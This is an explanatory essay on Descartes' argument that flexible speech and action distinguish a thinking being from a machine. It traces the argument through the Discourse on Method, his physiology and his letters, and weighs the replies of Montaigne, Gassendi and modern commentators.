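# Descartes' language test: the argument that speech marks a thinking being, from 1637 to large language models

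## What Descartes thought a body could do without a mind

Descartes' language test is a way of telling a thinking being from a machine by its speech. The French philosopher and mathematician René Descartes (1596–1650) set it out in the fifth part of his *Discours de la méthode* (1637), the *Discourse on the Method*. He allowed that someone might build a machine that utters words, but held that no machine could arrange them to answer the sense of whatever people say in front of it, as even very dull people can. He therefore took such speech as a sign of a thinking soul, and concluded that animals, which lack it, have no such soul. Philosophers have disputed the argument ever since, and they have a new reason to now that large language models, which are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text, can hold a conversation.

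Descartes thought that a body without a mind, working only as a machine, could see, in a sense, and could also remember, look for food and run away from danger. He had a theory of how it did these things.

### Nerves, spirits and muscles

The theory is in Descartes' *Treatise on the Human Being* (George MacDonald Ross's translation, 1999), usually called the *Treatise on Man* in English. Hall dates the work to 1632 in *Descartes' Physiological Method*. Descartes held it back after the Roman Catholic Church condemned Galileo, and it was published only in 1662, twelve years after his death. In it, he asks the reader to imagine that God makes a statue or machine of earth, as much like one of us as possible, with everything inside it that it needs to walk, eat and breathe. He promises to describe the body first, then the soul, then their union, but the text breaks off before it reaches the soul.

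The heart drives this machine. Its heat thins the blood, and the liveliest and finest particles go up to the brain, because the arteries leading there run most directly from the heart and moving bodies tend to continue in a straight line. The arteries around the pineal gland, a small gland near the middle of the brain, have holes so narrow that only the finest particles get through. Descartes calls these particles "animal spirits", a misleading name for modern readers because they are ordinary matter. He describes them as an "extremely subtle wind", or a very pure flame.

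In Descartes' account, the spirits flow from the cavities of the brain through pores into the nerves, which are tubes, and then into the muscles, which change shape and move the limbs. The nerves also contain fine threads that run from the sense organs to the inner surface of the brain. When a hand touches a hot pan, the heat jerks the threads that end in the skin. The threads pull open certain pores in the brain, spirits rush through those pores into the nerves of the arm, and the hand pulls away. This can happen without anyone deciding to move the hand or feeling the heat. Descartes compares the body to a church organ, in which the heart and arteries are the bellows and the objects around us are the fingers on the keys.

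The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008) argues in *God's Machines* that the Cartesian body is more than a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with a ready-made output. As the spirits flow through the brain, they sometimes alter its structure, so the body's response to a stimulus depends partly on what has happened to it before. Wheeler describes the body as a collection of special-purpose systems, each of which produces suitable behaviour within its own range of tasks, and some of which can adapt within that range. I take "special-purpose" to be a modern gloss, but Descartes' physiology supports it, and the body he describes is more adaptable than rigid clockwork.

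### What the body does alone

At the end of the treatise Descartes lists what such a machine can do, and Wheeler quotes the list at length. It begins with digestion, the heartbeat, growth, breathing, waking and sleeping. It then covers functions that many people even now would call psychological. The sense organs take in light, sounds, smells, tastes and heat. These qualities leave an impression in the imagination and in the "common sense", the part of the brain where the different senses meet, and the memory retains it. The machine also has the inner movements of the appetites and of the passions, which for Descartes are states such as fear, hunger or joy. Its limbs move in ways that suit its passions and memories as well as the objects around it.

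Descartes extended this even to hunger. He thought that hunger starts with activity in certain nerves of the stomach, and that this activity is enough to make the body find food and eat it. A mind may also feel the hunger, but the body doesn't need one to carry out these movements.

One sentence in the treatise seems to grant still more, though the French is ambiguous. In Ross's English, Descartes writes that memory makes the soulless machine capable of imitating all the movements that real people make "with a soul present". Taken literally, this would include the movements of the tongue and lips in conversation, and a test would have nothing left to detect. But the French phrase, *en sa présence*, can also mean "in front of the machine", in which case Descartes is saying that the machine can copy what it has seen others do. This reading fits a passage on memory better, and it leaves open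 whether a machine could do the right thing when it had nobody to copy.

On the usual interpretation, Descartes denied that the machine had any conscious experience. Wheeler reports that the philosophers Gordon Baker and Katherine Morris disagree. They think Descartes allowed that machines could "see" and "feel pain" in the sense of responding differently to slightly different stimuli. Wheeler doubts that Descartes would have called this consciousness, since every garden automaton would then have had some, and his doubt seems fair. But he also thinks the dispute makes consciousness a poor basis for a sharp distinction between what mechanism can and cannot do.

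### The machines he had seen

When Descartes compared a body to a machine, his readers would have thought of some of the most admired objects in Europe. A mechanical cock on the cathedral clock at Strasbourg had flapped its wings and crowed the hours since the fourteenth century. A sixteen-inch monk of iron and wood, attributed to Juanelo Turriano, clockmaker to the emperor Charles V, survives from about 1560. It walks, turns its head, beats its breast and lifts a cross to its lips. By the early seventeenth century, builders were also using pinned barrels, rotating cylinders whose pegs trip levers in a fixed order, so that a single stream of water could operate a whole scene.

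The grandest waterworks in France were at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, outside Paris, where Henry IV had brought in Italian engineers, the Francini brothers. A mechanical Orpheus played his lyre while animals and trees leaned towards him, and a mechanical Perseus came down to kill a dragon. Descartes lived in the town for a while as a young man, according to *God's Machines*, a History Today article with the same title as Wheeler's chapter.

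These gardens, or others like them, gave Descartes his best analogy for the body. The nerves are the water pipes, the muscles are the engines and springs, and the spirits are the water. Objects that strike the senses are like visitors who step on a particular flagstone without knowing what it does. If the visitors approach a bathing Diana, she hides in the reeds, and if they go after her, Neptune comes forward and threatens them with his trident. The figures respond rather aptly to what the visitors do, through pipes alone. Descartes adds that when God gives the body a rational soul, it will sit in the brain like an engineer stationed where all the pipes meet, who can start, stop or change the movements.

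Some of the figures also made sounds. Descartes writes in the *Traité de l'homme* that water can make the machines play instruments and even *prononcer quelques paroles*, pronounce a few words. He had thus granted that machines could talk, though not that they could converse, some five years before the *Discourse*. The fifteenth-century accounts of Philip the Good, Duke of Burgundy, do mention an owl in a box at the castle of Hesdin that answered anything one asked it. A wooden figure in the same collection spoke "by a trick", and presumably a person spoke for the owl too.

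People made all of these, and Descartes expected far more of what God made. In the *Discours* he compares the many moving machines that people can build from very few parts with the multitude of bones, muscles, nerves, arteries and veins in a single animal. Since pipes and flagstones could make a statue of Diana hide, he saw no reason why a machine with so many more parts could not be a dog.

### What he meant by thought

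Descartes was still a dualist. He held that mind and body are two distinct substances, one that thinks and one that takes up space. According to *L'homme cartesien*, a study of his view of the human being, the two have nothing in common in their natures, and each can exist without the other. In a letter of 1638, translated by Jonathan Bennett in the *Selected Correspondence of Descartes* (2013), Descartes argues that we clearly conceive the two natures as different, and from this we know that they are different in reality. In his view, a disorder of the body can disturb the soul's thinking while the two are joined, but the soul does not need the body in order to think.

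That inference can be challenged, because two very different descriptions can be of the same thing. Descartes raises a similar challenge in the same letter, where he acknowledges that one may wonder whether the nature that thinks is also the nature that occupies space. He answers that his method makes the thinking nature known only as something that thinks. Here it matters only that dualism and mechanism went together for him. Once he had attributed everything except thinking to the body, thinking was the soul's only remaining function.

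Descartes uses "thought" to cover more than reasoning. In the letter he applies it to everything the soul does, including willing, seeing, hearing and choosing one movement over another, "so far as they depend on the soul". That condition separates the physical process of seeing from the awareness of what is seen. Light striking the eye, threads moving and pores opening can all happen in a machine, but the soul's awareness of a colour is thought. He likewise distinguishes breathing from seeming to breathe. A man who argues "I am breathing, therefore I exist" doesn't prove that he exists, because he would first have to show that he really is breathing. If he means that it seems to him that he is breathing, the argument works, but then it is only another way of saying "I am thinking, therefore I exist".

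Descartes separates the feeling of pain from the bodily movements in the same way. When something pulls the threads of a nerve so hard that they break, the resulting movement in the brain gives the soul, if there is one, occasion to feel pain. Without a soul, the threads still break, the same movement occurs in the brain, and the body may well let out a cry that sounds no different to an onlooker.

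### Voice, speech and the fox on the ice

The older view of animals, taught in the universities, came from Aristotle. Aristotelians recognised three levels of soul, or three parts of one. Plants have the vegetative powers of growth and nutrition, animals also have sensation and movement, and only human beings have reason as well. In this view, a dog perceives, remembers and wants things because it has a sensitive soul. Descartes' list of what the body does alone nearly matches the functions of that soul, and he openly concluded that the machine needs no vegetative or sensitive soul. He wrote that it needs no principle of life beyond its blood and spirits and the heat of its heart, which he considered the same sort of fire that burns in lifeless things.

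Aristotle also distinguished animal sounds from language. In the *Politics* he says that other animals have voice, which they use to signal pleasure and pain to each other, as a dog does when it yelps at a blow. Only human beings have speech, which they use to set out what is useful or harmful, and so what is just or unjust, such as whether the blow was deserved.

Michel de Montaigne, the French essayist, rejected this view. In *Apology for Raymond Sebond*, a long essay of the late sixteenth century, he asks how anyone can know "the secret and internal motions of animals" well enough to call them stupid. When he plays with his cat, who knows whether she is amusing herself with him? If people and animals fail to understand each other, he says, the fault may be as much ours as theirs; we do not understand Basques either. He observes that a horse can tell an angry bark from a harmless one. Animals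 also use their voices to complain, rejoice, call for help and invite one another to love, and he asks what this is if not speech. Aristotle would have called it voice, which he accepted that animals have. He and Montaigne disagree less about what animals do than about how much of it should count as language.

Montaigne's best example of animal reasoning is a fox. He says the people of Thrace used to send one ahead when they wanted to cross a frozen river. The fox put its ear to the ice, listened for the current, and went on or turned back depending on how near the water sounded. Montaigne thinks it must have reasoned much as we would: what makes a noise is moving, what moves is not frozen, what is not frozen is liquid, and what is liquid gives way. He finds it absurd to attribute the fox's behavior to sharp hearing alone. He is applying a general rule, that we ought "from like effects to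 conclude like faculties".

Montaigne's friend Pierre Charron, a priest, gave much of this material a more orderly form in *Of Wisdom* (1601), and Descartes later named the two men together when he answered them. Descartes objected in particular to Montaigne's remark, which *Montaigne and Ethics* discusses, that there is more difference between one man and another than between some animals and some men. The remark puts people and animals on a single scale, with some overlap, whereas Descartes wanted them to be two kinds of thing.

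### Why he needed an outward sign

Most of us judge by Montaigne's rule most of the time, and it is not a foolish one, but the fountains show that like effects can have unlike causes. Diana hides when a stranger comes near, as a startled bather would, but she is a figure moved by water in pipes. The fox is a much harder case, because it tests the ice and acts on the result. Descartes had no detailed account of a mechanism that could do this, so he relied on a general theory and on his great confidence in what God could build.

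In the letter of 1638, Descartes imagines a man who has grown up without seeing an animal and has made automata in the shapes of men, horses, dogs and birds. They walk, eat and breathe, cry when struck and run from loud noises. Sometimes he cannot tell the human figures from real people, and experience has taught him only two ways to do so, both of which Descartes had just published in the *Discourse*. The automata never answer questions by word or sign, except by chance, and although their movements are precise, they fail at some things worse than any fool. Descartes thinks that if this man saw a real dog, he would notice the same two shortcomings and take it for an automaton too, but a far better one than his own because nature made it.

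The story shows how little we can conclude from animals' resemblance to us. Descartes says we believe that animals feel as we do only because some of their outward actions look like ours, and that this is "in no way sufficient" to show that anything similar goes on inside them. But the story does not prove that the man raised among automata would judge animals correctly. His upbringing may have prepared him to judge dogs as poorly as growing up among dogs would have, and Descartes assumes that animals fail both tests.

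But we can judge another creature only by its outward actions. Descartes could be certain of his own thinking from within, but he could not look into the mind of a dog or a neighbour. He held that a body alone could produce a cry of pain, flee, make a well-aimed search for food, or learn a trick from experience, so none of these was evidence of thought. Evidence would have to come from an observable action that no arrangement of the body's parts could explain.

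## The talking machine in the Discourse on Method

In Part V of the *Discourse*, after describing the body as a machine made by God, Descartes imagines machines that imitate animals and people. If a machine had the organs and outward shape of an ape, or of any other animal without reason, he says we would have no means of telling it from the animal. If it had the shape of a human body and copied our actions as far as was practicable, we would still have two "very certain" means (*deux moyens très certains*) of recognising that it was not a real human being. The first is to talk to it, and the second is to watch how it copes with the whole range of things that people have to do. Keith Gunderson (1964), in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, and Machines*, called these the language test and the action test, and the names are still used.

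### A phrase for every touch

Descartes states the language test twice. He first says that such machines could never use words or other signs by putting them together (*en les composant*) as we do to declare our thoughts to others. Because he includes "other signs", a person without a voice could pass the test, and even a perfect voice would not be enough for a machine to pass.

Massey, in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, calls this the "intuitive uncritical formulation" and the sentence after it the critical one. The first is hard to use as a test because we would already have to know that a machine has thoughts to know that it is declaring them. We can apply the second just by listening to check whether the subject can, in Massey's gloss, give an appropriate verbal response to anything someone might say in its presence.

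Before he denies that a machine could pass his language test, Descartes grants that he can easily conceive of one that utters words, and even utters some of them fittingly (*à propos*) in response to physical actions that cause a change in its organs. If you touch it in one place, it asks what you want, and if you touch it in another, it cries out that you are hurting it. Anyone who had visited the fountains could imagine how this might work. Stepping on a flagstone there brought out a figure of Neptune, and touching a machine's arm could similarly open a pipe that sounded a phrase.

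Translators differ over the first phrase. In the English that Wheeler quotes, the machine asks "what you want of it". Massey has it ask what one wishes to say to it, which is closer to the French, *ce qu'on lui veut dire*. In that version the machine invites a conversation it cannot carry on. The second phrase is a complete statement about pain rather than a cry, but this doesn't trouble Descartes. He thinks a builder could put in a complaint as easily as a cry, so a machine's statement that it is in pain is not yet evidence that it is.

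Descartes then denies that the machine could arrange its words in varied ways (*diversement*) to answer the meaning of everything people say in front of it (*pour répondre au sens de tout ce qui se dira en sa présence*). Even the dullest people (*les plus hébétés*) can do this.

*Diversement* excludes a machine with a stock of fixed phrases. The word *sens* also rules out a machine that responds only to the sound of words. Descartes' machines have ears, so a builder could presumably attach a phrase to a sound as well as to a touch. Suppose that the words "How are you" make a machine reply "Very well, thank you". It will give the same reply to "How are you going to pay for this?" and no reply to "Are you keeping well?", because it responds to sound, which is a poor guide to what the speaker means.

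*Tout* ("everything") sets the strictest requirement, but the English that Wheeler quotes omits it and has only "what is said in its presence". Nobody can say everything to a machine, so no conversation could complete the test. An examiner would have to choose the subjects freely, change them without warning, and stop when satisfied.

Descartes compares the machine with the dullest people, so its answers need not be clever or even true. A slow person who says "I don't know what you mean" at the right moment has responded to the meaning of a remark, but a machine that says it to every remark has not. Reciting the whole of the *Aeneid* would not count as responding either.

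### The clock that keeps better time than we do

In the action test, Descartes also concedes that such machines might do several things as well as any of us, or perhaps better, but he says they would fail *infailliblement* (without exception) in some others. We would then discover that they acted only from the disposition of their organs (the arrangement of their parts), not *par connaissance* (from understanding).

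His best example is a clock, which comes a little later, when he applies the test to animals. A clock consists only of wheels and springs and can do almost nothing except keep time, but it does that more accurately than we can with all our good sense. Nobody concludes that it understands time. In the same passage, Descartes argues that if outstanding skill in one task proved that animals had minds, they would have more mind than any of us and would do better than us at everything. They don't, so he judges them by their failures at other tasks rather than by their skill at one.

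People fail at tasks too, so a failure shows that something is a machine only if nobody with any understanding would fail that way. Erion (2001), in *The Cartesian Test for Automatism*, therefore takes the action test to be a test of common sense. On the traditional interpretation, it tests whether an agent is acting on principles. Erion argues that the common-sense reading makes Descartes' test stronger than the mathematician Alan Turing's later test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Descartes' wording gives Erion some support. The machine must act as we do in *toutes les occurrences de la vie* (all the occurrences of life), and most of these, such as a wet floor or a guest who arrives early, don't call for principles.

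*Animal Minds*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, follows the traditional interpretation, on which acting through reason means acting on general principles that one can apply to an open-ended number of circumstances. It gives the example of a kingfisher, which dives at a fish in accordance with Snell's law, the rule for how light bends when it enters water. Descartes could accept this and still deny that the law is the bird's reason for acting, since the bird shows no sign of using it anywhere else. The two interpretations are closer than they look, because on both, a machine is revealed as a machine when it meets a case that its maker did not provide for.

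### Reason as a universal instrument

Descartes then says why the machines must fail. Reason is *un instrument universel*, a universal instrument, which can serve in all sorts of situations, whereas organs need a particular disposition for each particular action. It is therefore "morally impossible" for one machine to contain enough different organs to make it act in all the occurrences of life as our reason makes us act. We can set the argument out like this:

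1. A machine acts only from the disposition of its organs.
2. Organs need a particular disposition for each particular action.
3. Acting well in all the situations of life takes an enormous variety of actions.
4. It is morally impossible for one machine to contain enough different organs for all of them.
5. So every machine will fail in some situations where reason would have guided us.
6. Reason is a universal instrument, which serves in every sort of situation.
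7. So a being that acts well in all the situations of life acts from reason, and not only from the disposition of its organs.

Descartes never states the third step, though he needs it. The seventh is the conclusion that most readers have drawn for him, but Lex Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, thinks they are wrong. In Newman's view, both tests can only rule reason out as the source of a piece of behaviour. On his reading, Descartes believed that machines could imitate the outward effects of reason, much as the last domino in a row falls the same way whether a lever or a person started the row.

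The wording of Part V partly supports Newman, since Descartes introduces the tests as ways to recognise that the machines are *not* real human beings. But he also says that no machine could pass. If so, anything that passes is more than a machine, and he can hardly have overlooked this. In a letter of 1649, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body", which is hard to read as describing a purely negative test.

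The steps depend heavily on what a machine is, and Wheeler separates three things Descartes could mean by the word. A "type-a" machine is any material system that runs by blind physical causation, including the physical universe as a whole.

A "type-b" machine can also work properly or badly. A broken clock also obeys the laws of physics, so to say what is wrong with it we need more than those laws. We need the idea that a clock is supposed to tell the time. Wheeler notes that Descartes wavered over where this standard comes from in a living body. In the *Meditations*, Descartes discusses a patient with dropsy, whose throat is dry although the body does not need a drink. He says that when we call this body's nature disordered, we are only applying a label from outside. But he also held that God designed the body, and a designer's intentions could supply the standard.

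A "type-c" machine is a type-b machine that is also built for a special purpose, or is an integrated collection of special-purpose parts. Wheeler thinks the talking machine of the *Discourse* is type-c, as are the bodies of animals and humans.

Step 1 holds for all three types, but step 2 holds only for type c. According to Wheeler, Descartes thought that every type-b machine in the actual world was also a type-c machine, though he could conceive of one that was not. The argument depends on there being no such exception, because a machine whose organs did not need a separate disposition for each action could cope with endless situations without endless organs. Step 4 would then no longer follow. The obvious candidate for such a machine is a general-purpose computer, which did not exist in Descartes' time.

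Step 2 is too strong even for the machines Descartes knew. A clock uses the same mechanism to strike once at one o'clock and twelve times at noon. In Descartes' own physiology, the spirits reshape the brain as they flow, so the same touch can produce one movement today and a different one next week. "Each particular action" is therefore better read as something like "each kind of task", as Wheeler's term "special-purpose" suggests. This reading makes the premise easier to believe, but it also reduces the number of organs the machine needs. Descartes doesn't say how many kinds of task there are in a human life or how many organs would fit in a body. Without some idea of both, it is hard to be sure that a body couldn't hold enough organs.

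Wheeler points out that the claim that reason serves in "all kinds of situations" need not cover every situation, since in ordinary English the phrase means a wide range of them. Someone in all kinds of trouble isn't in every possible trouble. The French *toutes sortes de rencontres* can be just as loose, although *universel* suggests every situation. If reason serves in a very wide range of situations but not all, it may differ only in degree from a large enough collection of special mechanisms.

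Some modern critics deny that human reason is a universal instrument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Marc Hauser and Peter Carruthers the view that reason is more like a Swiss army knife, with separate capacities for navigation, physical problems and group life. If they are right, step 6 is false, and human beings are also collections of special-purpose parts, though better equipped than Descartes thought any machine could be. The uneven skills of animals would then show that their intelligence is specialised, not that they have none.

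Other critics accept Descartes' definition of reason but say that some animals meet it. The same article describes an experiment in which researchers trained some honeybees to fly down whichever corridor matched the colour of the room they had come through, and others to choose the corridor that didn't match. When the researchers replaced the colours with smells, the bees kept following the rule they had learned. The bees had applied a general rule to something new, though Descartes could reply that carrying one rule from sight to smell falls far short of a universal instrument.

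### Does the reason cover speech?

Descartes follows the action test with an explanation about actions, introduced by the word *car* ("for"). He gives no such explanation after the language test, saying only that he can conceive of a machine that utters words but not of one that arranges them to suit every remark. So he seems to leave the more famous of his two tests without an argument.

Wheeler thinks the same argument supports both the language test and the action test. He interprets the inability to converse as a special case of the inability to behave suitably in every context. His evidence is that Descartes does not mention language when he explains why machines fall short. This evidence is not very strong, because Descartes would also have left out language if he had meant the explanation for the action test alone.

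The talking machine itself is a better argument for Wheeler's view. It says one phrase when you touch it in one spot and another when you touch it elsewhere, so it has a particular disposition for each particular action, and its actions are utterances. The argument works just as well if we replace "action" with "answer" in the second step and "situations" with "remarks" in the third. It then says that each answer needs its own disposition and people can make far too many different remarks, so no machine will have an answer for all of them.

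Those who separate the tests can point out that Descartes calls them the first and second means. Erion follows Gunderson in treating them as distinct elements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and finds two independent arguments, one that animals lack thought and one that they lack reason. By "thought" it means occurrent thought, the kind that strikes someone at a particular moment. Like statements, such thoughts have content that can be true or false, and they need not concern what is in front of us or what we are doing. We can think or talk about Caesar's death over breakfast. On this account, speech is a sign of thought because it expresses thought, so the argument doesn't require counting organs.

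This explains very well why Descartes associated speech with thought, and it suits his first formulation, about declaring our thoughts to others. But it doesn't explain why a machine without thoughts could not produce the same words. Such a machine trivially has no thoughts to declare. Whether it could arrange words to suit everything that people say is a further question, and the only point in the passage that bears on it is the shortage of organs. The language test therefore needs the argument about the universal instrument, wherever Descartes put it. The two tests are still distinct in use. A paralysed man who can talk can take only the first, and Montaigne, who could not understand the Basques, might have had to rely on the second to judge them.

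### "Morally impossible"

Descartes uses the word *moralement* twice in the passage, neither time in an ethical sense. Before he reaches the tests, he imagines machines that imitate our actions as far as *moralement il serait possible*, where he is talking about how good a copy anyone could make. For the second occurrence, Massey keeps "morally impossible", while the translation Wheeler quotes has "for all practical purposes impossible". Wheeler accepts the philosopher John Cottingham's defence of that rendering, though he notes that Baker and Morris read the phrase differently.

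Cottingham relies on section 205 of Part IV of Descartes' *Principles of Philosophy* (1644; Jonathan Bennett's version, 2008). Descartes says there that something is morally certain if we are sure enough of it for everyday life, even though it remains uncertain in relation to the absolute power of God. For example, people who have never been to Rome are sure that it is a town in Italy, even though everyone who told them so could have been lying.

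His other example is a letter in cipher. A reader tries to decode a Latin document by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. If the result makes good sense, the reader will not doubt the key. Descartes grants that the writer may have used a different key and meant something else, but he calls this hardly credible, especially if the document is long. A wrong key might turn three letters into a Latin word by luck, but it would have to do the same for every word on the page. Descartes defends his physics in the same way, arguing that he has derived so many properties of magnets, fire and the whole visible world from a few principles that the principles could hardly be false.

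Descartes contrasts this with absolute certainty, which we have when we think something cannot be false. He bases it on God, who is no deceiver and so would not have given us a faculty that misleads us even when we use it properly. Mathematical proofs have this kind of certainty, and so does our knowledge that material things exist.

Descartes very probably used *moralement* in its practical sense in Part V of the *Discourse*. Newman notes that he had already drawn the contrast in Part IV, immediately before, where matters are morally certain if it would be extravagant to doubt them. This earlier passage matters because the *Principles* came out seven years after the *Discourse*, and Descartes's vocabulary could have changed by then.

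In step 4, then, Descartes means that nobody could seriously expect to find enough organs in one machine, although the idea involves no contradiction. He can still call his tests "very certain", just as we are very certain about Rome. If the shortage of organs is his only reason for saying that one cannot conceive of a machine that answers everything, he probably means that he can't see how anybody would build one. Philosophers still disagree about how much he was conceding.

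The cipher is a useful comparison for conversation too, though Descartes does not make it himself. A machine might give one apt reply by luck, as a wrong key might yield one Latin word, but a hundred apt replies on subjects of our choosing could not credibly be luck. The comparison is limited, however, because luck is not the only alternative to reason. A longer letter makes it less and less likely that a wrong key fits by accident, but a machine's replies might come from some mechanism we haven't thought of, which can go on giving good answers for as long as we care to talk.

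### The man who built his own automata

Descartes returned to both tests in 1638, in a reply to queries about the *Discourse* that he addressed to his friend Henri Reneri, who was to pass it on to Alphonse Pollot. The French edition of the *Correspondance* (2015) dates the reply to March, and Bennett's English version to April or May. One answer tells the story of a man raised among automata. Descartes thinks the rest of us have believed since infancy that animals have feelings like our own, and that children and fools will laugh at anybody who openly denies it. He thinks we should distrust our childhood opinions most of all, so he wants a judge who never held this one.

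Descartes writes that experience would have taught the man (*l'expérience auroit appris*) that only the two means on page 57 of the *Discourse* are useful for telling his human figures from real people. The man can learn this from experience because he knows which figures he made, so he can try a method and check whether it gave the right answer.

Descartes says that his automata never answer "to the point of what one asks them" (*à propos de ce dont on les interroge*) "unless by chance" (*si ce n'est par hasard*). In the *Discourse*, he had used *à propos* for the fitting words a machine could say when someone touched it, but here he uses it for the kind of answer a machine cannot give to a question. The phrase "unless by chance" is new, and it means that one good answer does not prove that the speaker thinks.

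Descartes also supposes that the man knows about God, or has at least noticed how far human-made things fall short of plants. A plant is full of ducts too small to see, through which juices rise to the ends of the branches, where they mix and dry to form leaves, flowers and fruit. The man firmly believes that if God or nature had made automata to imitate us, those automata would do it far better than his own.

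So when the man takes real animals for automata, he also denies that they have real feeling or passion. Descartes asks whether we should trust the man's judgment, which he reaches knowing the facts, or the one we reached as children and have kept out of habit.

The man's conclusion about feeling goes beyond his evidence, because the two tests were supposed to detect understanding. Newman fills the gap with a principle of parsimony, that we should not suppose things that explain nothing. If mechanism accounts for everything an animal does, we have no reason to suppose that it has a soul, or the feelings that depend on one. The man would accept this principle easily, because he had built figures that cried out when he struck them without giving any of them a soul.

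Experience has also taught him only that the automata from his own workshop fail both tests, not that every automaton must, and he believes that God's would be far better than his. They might be better only at walking and breathing, or also at answering questions, and he cannot learn which from his own machines. If he met a creature that answered whatever he asked, he would need the argument about organs to show that it was not just a very good machine. But that argument is less convincing when the maker is God, since God has put more ducts in a plant than the man can see.

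## Magpies, madmen and deaf signers

Like the man raised among automata, Descartes could judge a dog only by what it did. Since dogs bark and magpies can learn words, he needed a rule for deciding which animal sounds, if any, count as speech. He gave a rough one in the *Discourse* and a more exact one in a November 1646 letter to William Cavendish, Marquess of Newcastle, an exiled English royalist renowned for training horses. In February 1649 he told the Cambridge philosopher Henry More how much he thought an animal's lack of speech could prove.

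### Parrots, and people born deaf

In Part V of the *Discourse*, soon after the two tests, Descartes argues that animals don't lack speech because they lack the organs for it. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words as well as we can, but he says they cannot speak as we do, "showing that they think what they are saying", in the English translation that Appalachian State University's *Descartes on the significance of language* reprints. By his account, people born deaf and mute lack the organs that others use for speaking, but they usually invent signs to make themselves understood, and these serve them as well as speech would.

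People born deaf have working tongues but lack hearing, and with it the usual way of learning to talk. This supports Descartes' argument, because they did not simply pick up their signs from the talk around them. Modern research supports him too. In *Spontaneous sign systems created by deaf children in two cultures*, Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander (1998) studied deaf children in the United States and Taiwan whose hearing parents had not taught them a sign language. The children made up gestures and combined them in consistent patterns, which were similar in the two countries.

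Descartes concludes that animals have no reason at all, rather than just less than people, because "very little is needed to talk". If a little reason is enough for speech, as the dullest people show, an animal with even a little should be able to say a few sentences.

### The letter to Newcastle

Descartes tells Newcastle that he disagrees with Montaigne and others who attribute thought to animals. He grants that some animals are stronger than we are, and that some may be cunning enough to deceive the shrewdest person, but he holds that they match or beat us only in things we do without thinking. We often walk and eat with our minds elsewhere. When we fall, we throw out our hands to protect our heads, even if we have firmly resolved not to. People say that sleepwalkers sometimes swim across rivers in which they would drown if awake. He argues that the passions do not depend on thought either,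 because although thoughts accompany them in us, they often arise against our will. Animals could therefore have them even more violently than we do.

Descartes says that none of our outward actions could show an observer that our body contains a thinking soul, except words or other signs that are relevant to whatever comes up (*à propos des sujets qui se présentent*) and do not express any passion. He explains each part of this exception by naming the cases he included it to address.

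Descartes includes "or other signs" to cover deaf people, whose gestures he counts as fully equal to words. He requires relevance to exclude parrots. A parrot that says "Shut the door" in the middle of a field has produced a good sentence, but one that has nothing to do with its surroundings, and it will say the same thing wherever it is.

Descartes is careful that his test excludes parrots but not madmen. He says that a madman's speech is still about something, even though it does not follow reason. In the *Meditations* he mentions madmen who believe they are made of glass. If you offer such a man a chair, he may refuse it for fear of shattering. His belief is absurd, but his answer fits the offer, and we can tell from it what he thinks. So Descartes does not require speakers to be sensible, just as he did not require them to be clever when he compared the machine with the dullest people.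 This is slightly at odds with his idea that reason enables us to suit our words to every remark. He would presumably say that the madman has reason but uses it badly.

A magpie taught to say good-day to its mistress when it sees her coming is harder to exclude, because its greeting is a word and fits the occasion. Descartes says that the training can only have worked by making the word express one of the bird's passions. If the magpie has always been given a titbit for saying it, the word expresses its hope of eating. He tells Newcastle, who had spent years teaching horses to perform, that the same is true of everything people teach dogs, horses and monkeys to do. Their tricks express fear, hope or joy, so the animals can perform them without any thought.

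Two letters that Descartes wrote in 1647 to Pierre Chanut, a French diplomat in Stockholm, help to explain what he thought was happening in the magpie. In one, he says that objects leave something like folds in the brain, and that a place that has been folded once folds again more easily. As a boy he loved a girl with a slight squint, and for a long time afterwards he felt drawn to people who squinted, until he noticed why. Folds of this kind could also connect the sight of the mistress with the titbit and with the movements of the magpie's throat. In the other letter, he says that we learn a language by connecting the sight or sound of a word, which is material, with its meaning, which is a thought. On this account, the magpie has connected "good-day" with a passion and its mistress has connected it with a thought, but a listener hears the same word from both.

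Des Chene (2005) retells a more impressive case from the sixteenth-century diplomat Girolamo Rorario. At a cardinal's house, Rorario saw a dog jump through hoops for the guests. When its trainer brought out a book of music, the dog jumped onto his knee and began to sing, varying its pitch and sometimes holding a note. Descartes would have said that the dog had learned a routine like the magpie's greeting, only longer. To find out whether the dog was reading the music, one would have to turn to another page and check whether the tune changed.

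### What it is to express a passion

The rule about passions must be interpreted as a rule about what produces the words, not about their subject. If it excluded all talk about passions, Descartes' own treatise on the passions, published in 1649, would be no evidence that its author could think. The rule would also exclude "I was hungry, but the bread had gone mouldy", which is about hunger but is not something a magpie says.

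Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher who revived ancient atomism, had already raised a difficulty for any such rule. In their 1641 exchange, translated by Jonathan Bennett in *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006), Gassendi expects Descartes to say that a dog barks from impulse and a man speaks from choice. Gassendi answers that causes are at work in the man too, and that what we call his choice is a stronger impulse overcoming a weaker one. He says the same thing happens in a dog that fears a beating but still rushes forward to snatch food. If Gassendi is right, some passion lies behind everything that anyone says.

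Descartes called this and Gassendi's other points about animals "grumblings" and did not answer them one by one. One answer that fits the later letter is that a passion may prompt a person to speak without accounting for what they say. Somebody who shouts "Fire!" may be doing little more than screaming. If he adds that there is a ladder behind the barn, his fear explains why he is shouting but not what he says about the ladder. By contrast, the magpie's hope of a titbit, together with its training, explains its whole performance.

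This is a sensible way to read the rule, but it lets in honeybees, which Descartes wanted to keep out. He tells Newcastle that they work like clocks, and that nobody has ever known an animal to use a sign to make other animals understand something unrelated to its passions. In the twentieth century the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out that a honeybee returning to the hive performs a dance whose angle and length indicate the direction and distance of food. The dance is a relevant sign, and it carries information that no passion contains, since appetite might explain why a bee dances but not the angle of the dance.

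Descartes could still argue that the bee is a mechanism like a clock, because it can report on only a few subjects, such as food and nest sites, and in only one way. But this argument relies on the *Discourse*, which requires a speaker to answer the sense of *everything* people say. The rule in the letter mentions only "what comes up", so on its own it can exclude the magpie but probably not the bee.

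### A language of their own

Gassendi also argued that animals lack human speech because they are not human, but have their own speech, which serves them as ours serves us. He anticipated the reply that even a delirious man can string words together to express his meaning, which the wisest animal cannot do. He answered that it is unjust to demand human language from animals and ignore the language they have.

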